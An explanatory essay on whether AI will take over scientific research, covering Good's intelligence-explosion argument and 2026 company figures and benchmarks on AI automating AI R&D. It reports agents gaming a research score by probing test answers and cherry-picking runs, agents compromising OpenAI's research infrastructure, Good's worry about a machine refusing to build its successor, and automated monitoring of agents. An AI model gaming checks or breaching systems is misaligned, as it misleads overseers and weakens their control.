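# Could AI be the last human invention? Whether AI will come to conduct most scientific and technological research

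## What it means to call AI the last human invention

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as writing software, proving theorems or planning experiments. Some of that work is research, and AI is itself a product of research. A machine that did research better than people could therefore improve its own design, and people might never need to invent anything again. The British statistician I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s, and the phrase "last invention" comes from him. Writers have since used the phrase for several claims, some much stronger than others.

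### Good's argument

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave an early version of this idea. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and with a little more money they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

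Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the argument into three sentences. Step by step it runs:

- Definition: an ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- Premise: designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
- Inference: an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
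- Further inference: there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
- Conclusion: the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's definition sets a very high bar because it requires the machine to outperform people at everything. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that AI already counts as superintelligent, because it combines roughly human language skill with a computer's speed and memory and can read a whole scientific literature in minutes. But Smith also called it "jagged", meaning that people are still better at some things, so the AI he describes does not meet Good's definition.

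Although the definition includes other abilities, the argument depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine that wrote poor poetry but designed machines better than any engineer would set off the same process. For AI, designing machines means AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer.

It is fairly safe to infer that such a machine could design better ones. It is a better designer than the people who designed it, so it should be able to improve on their work given the same materials and time. Good considered in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

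Getting from there to an intelligence explosion is much harder. The term usually means an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less, which requires improvements to keep coming faster. Diminishing returns could prevent this. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, smarter machines may only keep progress steady. A step that intelligence can't speed up, such as an experiment that has to run for a month, could also prevent it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating the full automation of AI R&D as enough for an explosion, and reply that the explosion may not follow for these two reasons.

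Their title uses the current name for the process Good described, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build the next. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people use the term inconsistently. Some definitions are so wide that they fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, while a recent narrow one covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The narrow case, in which people play no part, is full recursive self-improvement.

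Good allowed that he might be wrong. In the 1962 essay he considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling that would leave machines "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as finding information, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time over them. More recently, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult either to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. If that is right, both Good's "unquestionably" and a flat denial are too strong.

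### The condition on control

Writers who quote Good often cut his sentence off before the condition about docility. The organism.earth web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence at "need ever make". An essay in Gizmodo pointed out this omission and added that writers also leave out the paper's opening line, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good himself left the condition out of the paper's conclusion, where he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

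Good's conclusion holds only if the machine is docile. If it is not, people need at least one more invention, a way of controlling the machine, and they have to find it without help from the best inventor available. The condition is also slightly circular. People would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, so it must already be obedient enough to give good advice, and Good's sentence does not explain how to make it that obedient. Sixty years later, how to meet the condition is still an open research problem. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

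### Language models, training and agents

Good wrote in the paper's abstract that he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In 1962 he imagined training such a machine much as parents train a baby, by demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement. The AI systems that now take part in research fit this description fairly well.

Most of these systems are language models. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It is a large artificial neural network, a web of simple computing units with billions of adjustable connections. Training sets the strengths of those connections. The training software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts each connection slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning,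 in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to a good result, such as a program that passes its tests. All this takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Some scientific AI is more specialised, such as a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences.

On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a code editor or laboratory software, and feed the tools' output back to it, so that the system can pursue a task over many steps. An agent asked to speed up a program might read the code, change a line, run the program, find an error and try something else, without human input between steps. Much research is work of this kind, which is why recent claims about AI doing research often concern agents.

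### Three claims about who does the research

Good's conclusion is about what people need to do. They could still go on inventing after an ultraintelligent machine arrived, for pleasure or because they did not trust its results. People still play chess, although programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. Good made a firmer forecast for only one field, writing in the 1965 abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. For the rest of science, he wrote in 1962 only that it "would be possible" to let the machines tackle the most difficult problems.

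Someone who calls AI the last human invention may mean that AI could do all research, that AI does most research, or that people do none. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

The claim that AI could do all research is about ability, so it could be true while human scientists still did nearly all the work, if the machines had only just arrived. Cunningham and colleagues call this state automatability: AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least equal to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Automation happens when the work is actually handed over to AI. They note that people could keep research jobs long after AI was able to do them, because new technology spreads slowly or because of regulation. Since the definition requires equal cost, a system that matches a good chemist at a hundred times the chemist's salary does not make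 chemistry automatable. A company may also automate work before it is automatable in this sense, if AI does the job somewhat worse than people but cheaply enough that the company accepts the drop in quality.

"AI does most research" is a claim about practice, and it requires a definition of "most", since AI's shares of tasks, working hours and discoveries can differ widely. The claim can also be true while people still have a large role. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts AI as leading a task when it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research in this sense, people would still supervise all of it. The Decoder described a future scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or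 even 100,000 and people keep control of the direction. AI would then do nearly all the research, but the company would still depend on its staff.

The strongest claim, "people do none", requires AI to choose the research questions, do the work and judge the answers. Nobody has reported anything like this in AI R&D. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. OpenAI says that people there still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Even if every step in Good's argument held, it would show at most that people could stop doing research, not that they would.

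### Invention and innovation

An invention is a new idea that works, and it becomes an innovation when people bring it into use. A molecule that kills a dangerous bacterium in a dish is an invention, but before it becomes an innovation, somebody has to test it in patients, win a regulator's approval, set up production and persuade doctors to prescribe it.

Good's conclusion covers only inventions. Even if a machine ended the need for people to invent, people could still have years of work to do on each new idea, and a large number of new ideas might well add to that work. So AI can take over one step of research, or even most of research, without speeding up innovation as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues make a related argument that AI systems could rapidly get better at the narrow job of improving AI without improving as much at the broad range of tasks that have economic value.

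### The six stages of research

Measuring how much research AI does requires a list of research tasks. The research group Epoch AI published one for AI R&D in June 2026, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. The title refers to O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. Economists use O*NET to study automation, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks, and split a task wherever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. The tasks fall into six stages, which can be applied fairly easily to other sciences.

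| Stage | In AI R&D | In a laboratory science, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Which disease or material to study |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | A hypothesis and a plan for testing it |
| Build | Code and datasets | Samples and apparatus |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | The experiment itself |
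| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Measurements and their likely errors |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Papers and talks |

The proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s shows why the stages matter. Mathematicians worked out that they could prove the theorem, a famously hard problem, by checking a very large number of cases, and they had a computer check them. As Noahpinion notes, the computer did a mental task that people could not. Of the six stages, it did much of the running, while people chose the problem and designed the proof.

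Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. At level 2, AI assists while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything, and at level 3 it does large chunks under close direction. Level 4 corresponds to "leads" in Anthropic's figure, and at level 5 AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

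The list may also go out of date. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that as AI takes on more of the work, human effort could shift towards verifying that experiments were sound. That task would then be much more important than it is in a list based on today's jobs. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. For instance, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might never need to if they had another way of passing results to one another. A low score for memo-writing would then not indicate how close AI R&D was to running without people.

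## How much of the work inside AI companies AI now does

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much of their own research and engineering AI does. Broadly, agents at all three companies write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while staff choose what to work on and decide which results to believe. The companies are much less sure how far this has sped up their research, and none has shown that its research now goes even twice as fast.

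### Writing the code

AI has gone furthest in the build stage. Until early 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic cannot trace the origin of every line and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, not people.

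Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025.

Engineers now mostly direct agents and review what they produce. One Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. Staff there don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026. Claude also helps review code by reading every proposed change before the company merges it. When Anthropic tested this automatic reviewer on its past code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. People still have to look for the bugs it misses, and human review has become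 a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grows.

### Running experiments and reading the results

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch AI's six stages and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Output from monitoring training runs and giving technical help grew notably after that.

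Much of this work is troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this took about two hours instead of two to three days.

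Agents also do a lot of the analysis. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind run experiments, test hypotheses and examine the results, while researchers set the goals and decide which ideas are worth building on. Anthropic similarly considers Claude at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but thinks people are still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

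### Choosing, designing and communicating

High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. On its own, this is weak evidence that people do the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces. A decision that directs a month of work may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But Anthropic's account supports the same conclusion, reporting that Claude is far behind people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

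People also decide when to stop work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

AI's role in design is more mixed. In engineering, Claude can work out a method for a vaguely stated problem, so staff need to supply only the goal. In research, one Anthropic employee's rough summary was that "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Working with capable models has also left Anthropic with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so choosing between them is a bigger job than it used to be.

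The companies publish least about communication, but agents seem to be replacing some conversations between colleagues. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for help in one of its main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other channel staffed by people that now receives those requests instead. An Anthropic employee regretted a similar change there, and called each small favour that Claude now does "a lost bid for human collaboration".

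### The share of research that Claude leads

Counts of code cover only one stage of AI R&D. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (level 4) by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so roughly two thirds of all the work was at level 3, where AI does large parts under close human direction. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where AI is fully autonomous.

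Anthropic built the index from records of its work, such as Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to do the rating. Models from the same family did the work and judged who had led it, so if they overrate AI's part, the index will too. Written records can also be a poor guide to who led a task. If a researcher thinks about a problem for a week and then gives Claude a two-line request, the records may contain little besides the request and Claude's long reply.

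The steep rise may also overstate how much Claude improved, because the 26% counts only work that has reached level 4. If many tasks were just short of that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed many of them over it within months. The rise is good evidence that staff now hand over bigger pieces of work, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

Staff who supervise agents at Anthropic approve the results of the tasks they set, but software does nearly all the checking of the individual steps. Soni's report for Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents'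 work afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result itself. The definition is also fairly modest, because people still define the tasks and direct the work, and the tasks would take a researcher days, not months.

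The company's data fit this modest definition reasonably well. Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the hardest and vaguest tasks most often have unclear outcomes, excluding them inflates the success rates.

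OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person works. It warns that this does not mean one AI did more than three days of human research in a day. Several agents can run at once, and the total includes agents that other agents started.

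Running time is a rather poor measure of how much research agents produce. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in six hours, and a better model that finished the same work in half the time would lower the total. Spending has the same defect. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These sums show that researchers rely heavily on agents, but they do not measure how much research the company got for the money.

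### Google DeepMind's search for a speed-up

The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google DeepMind tried to measure AI's effect on AI progress directly. AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and people check every change before release. Yet staff fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to steer or contribute to the other 88% or so. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how much people are still involved. These percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which covers AI R&D work in general rather than code changes.

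The laboratory looked for a speed-up by comparing how quickly its Gemini models improved before and after 1 April 2026 on an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before that date and by 0.118 points a month after it, about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only a few months of models to compare, the data are compatible with no speed-up and do not rule out a moderate one. Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

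The assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. People remained central to choosing research directions, planning experiments and diagnosing problems in training. Claude did something close to this last task in Anthropic's example of the crashing jobs, but that single impressive case may not be typical of the whole stage.

Google's leaders have sounded more confident than the safety report. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their next version. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 30 November that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up model development and improved performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

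The report and the interview could both be right. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out in October and November, after the September data in the report. AI could also save researchers a lot of work on each model without changing the overall trend enough for a test to detect. But a quick run of releases is poor evidence of faster research, because a company can release several versions of much the same design. Google's parent company also allocated about $205 billion to AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026, and more computing power would improve the models even if agents contributed nothing. Unless a repeat of the October measurement gives a different result, the finding of no significant speed-up has better support than Kavukcuoglu's explanation.

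### Why more output is not the same as faster research

Anthropic has given three very different estimates of how much AI helps its staff. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The lowest estimate is also the latest, so progress between the three dates can't explain the gap.

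The figure for code is the easiest to discount. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily produce large amounts of code with very little value. A surprised reader asked why this would hold if the measure counts only code that people commit to the relevant repositories.

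Engineers presumably do not accept worthless code, but the code they accept can still be worth much less than the labour it would once have required. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not have been done otherwise, so presumably nobody had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting it as four years of progress would exaggerate its value.

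To answer Anthropic's question, staff had to imagine how much they would have done on the same projects without AI. The company suspects that many did not think carefully about the possible biases, and it expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined an earlier Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and pointed to its own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI R&D could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

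The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is very weak evidence of how today's agents affect speed. METR has since found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. But the trial remains a good reason to distrust self-estimates, because the developers had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

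Even a perfect measure of how much faster people work would not give the speed of research, because research needs more than labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold speed-up of research labour as one that is as useful to a company as having its employees run five times faster. Such a speed-up would not necessarily make research five times faster. The effect of labour is also hard to separate from that of other inputs. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They were using agents more, but they also had much more computing power, so we can't tell from the count how much of the rise came from the agents.

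### What the companies disclose

Almost everything outsiders know about this work comes from the companies that do it. The report from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's CSET found that the evidence depended almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

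The companies have released much more since then, but Sarma and colleagues at RAND found in October 2026 that there was still no systematic reporting. They listed what was missing: how much of the work AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated. Anthropic's index partly covers the first. Anthropic has also published the share of computing power for AI R&D that went to safety work (about 6% in a sample week in July), but that figure doesn't show how much went to experiments that AI directs.

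Where the ideas come from is probably the most important of these for judging whether AI is taking over invention. Two companies where agents write the code and run the experiments could report the same share of AI-written code and the same number of agent hours, even if people had all the good ideas at one and AI had them all at the other.

Longer reports do not always help. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the 217 pages that Google DeepMind published on Argon's safety, but often found scores in them with no way to tell what they meant. Giving outsiders access might help more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could, for example, sample the tasks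 that the index counts as led by Claude and ask the researchers involved who had the idea, how often they stepped in and whether the result was useful.

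## Whether AI can choose and carry out its own research

Company records rarely show whether a person or an AI had an idea, so researchers have built tests in which they decide beforehand how much to leave to the AI. The tests range from narrow ones, where the AI only has to make a given program run faster, to open ones, where it gets a research question and has to write a publishable paper. AI often beats skilled people when somebody else sets the goal and decides how to score the results. It does much worse when a task requires a deep new method, or when it has to judge for itself whether its research is any good.

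### Making a given program faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

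The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold figure does not mean that Anthropic can now train its own models 52 times as fast, and the comparison between models is more informative than the figure itself. The human figure covers a day's work at most, and a person with a month would presumably achieve a speed-up of well over 4 times.

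The task needs little judgement, because the model can time each change and keep whatever helps. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had overlooked, including some that interact in ways a person easily misses. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists, but he finds AI worse at anything "softer".

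### Finding a method for a given problem

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Safety researchers study this by having a weak AI model supervise a strong one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. In their main experiment, a small language model labels which of two chat replies is better, and a larger model learns from the labels, mistakes included. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

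(larger model's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (larger model's result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the larger model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000. The agents had the advantage of starting with the researchers' versions of the earlier methods and being able to submit unlimited attempts for scoring. But they also proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and analysed the results, and they succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

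People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, in addition to the problem and the score. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score.

The agents' methods did not transfer reliably. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that, on new datasets, the best method recovered 94% of the gap for checking maths answers but only 47% for checking code. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They partly blame their own set-up, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities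 of the data and models used to develop them.

The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

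Scoring agents on several tests instead of one can make their results more reliable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train small models to avoid ten faults, such as flattering or deceiving users. They scored each method on three to five tests at once and kept another test hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model on the hidden test, and the methods chosen for further testing also helped models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked against a single test, their results did not generalise.

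Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

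The comparison of starting points is more informative. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. If agents can try many methods with little effort, it hardly matters which one they try first. On problems like these, people probably contribute most by supplying a score that is hard to cheat.

### Choosing the next experiment

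Deciding what to try next takes research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and experiments to pursue and when to give one up. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to go about it. Nearly all measurements of AI's research taste concern tactical taste.

Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher took what proved to be a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was judged better 64% of the time.

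The 64% is less impressive because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models did better than the person only about 20% of the time. If these two sets are typical of weak and strong choices, a model like Mythos Preview would match researchers only if about two thirds of the researchers' choices were weak. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both figures come from the same moments.

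Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite evidence that AI systems in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But many models change their answers to two-choice questions about research and engineering when the options are swapped. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) therefore counts an answer to any of its 502 such questions as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders.

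Researchers also struggle to agree on what good taste is. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and models matched the experts' preferences less well than other researchers did. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the experts had discussed and revised their judgements, which the models could not do, and that before the discussion the experts agreed no more often than chance. The person who replied conceded both points. A model that disagrees with these experts may therefore have poor taste or merely different taste.

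*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring how experiments turn out. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model and human expert, writes and runs the code. *TasteVal* has eight unpublished tasks in areas such as selecting training data and protecting models against hostile prompts. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

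The main measure is the experimental compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of compute and the model used 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts' runs.

This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends may differ because progress within a run tends to flatten out, so a modest improvement in ability can produce a large rise in efficiency. For example, if an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better researcher can reach the same score in half the time.

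The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts always had the score, so we don't know how much their efficiency would have fallen without it. But the models did show a clear weakness in judging whether results were due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check, while the strongest experts measured at the start how much results varied by chance and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that.

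### Answering an open research question

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, generates its own ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. *Nature* published a paper about it in March 2026. Its best-known success came a year earlier, when peer reviewers for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, scored one of the system's three submissions above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew the paper, as they had agreed to do beforehand.

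The result is good evidence that AI can produce a complete paper that workshop reviewers will accept, though the bar for a workshop is usually lower than for the main conference. It is weaker evidence that AI can do good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that peer review involves a lot of luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI papers are also cheap to generate, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances. The AI Scientist's acceptance is more informative because we know it was one of three submissions, but three is a very small sample.

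Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it has processed before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

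The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' own early ideas. Things went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty:

- The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had sought could exist.
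- AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons as the human reviewers. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither went back to find a new approach.
- Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software and saw most of the same failures. This agent, however, overspent, using up its model budget in just over two days.

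Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders, as they disclose, are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Lack of time explains little, even though the original authors had months, because the agents left so much of their budgets unused. A stronger point in the agents' favor is that they had to submit a paper, whereas a human researcher with no good result could have decided not to write one.

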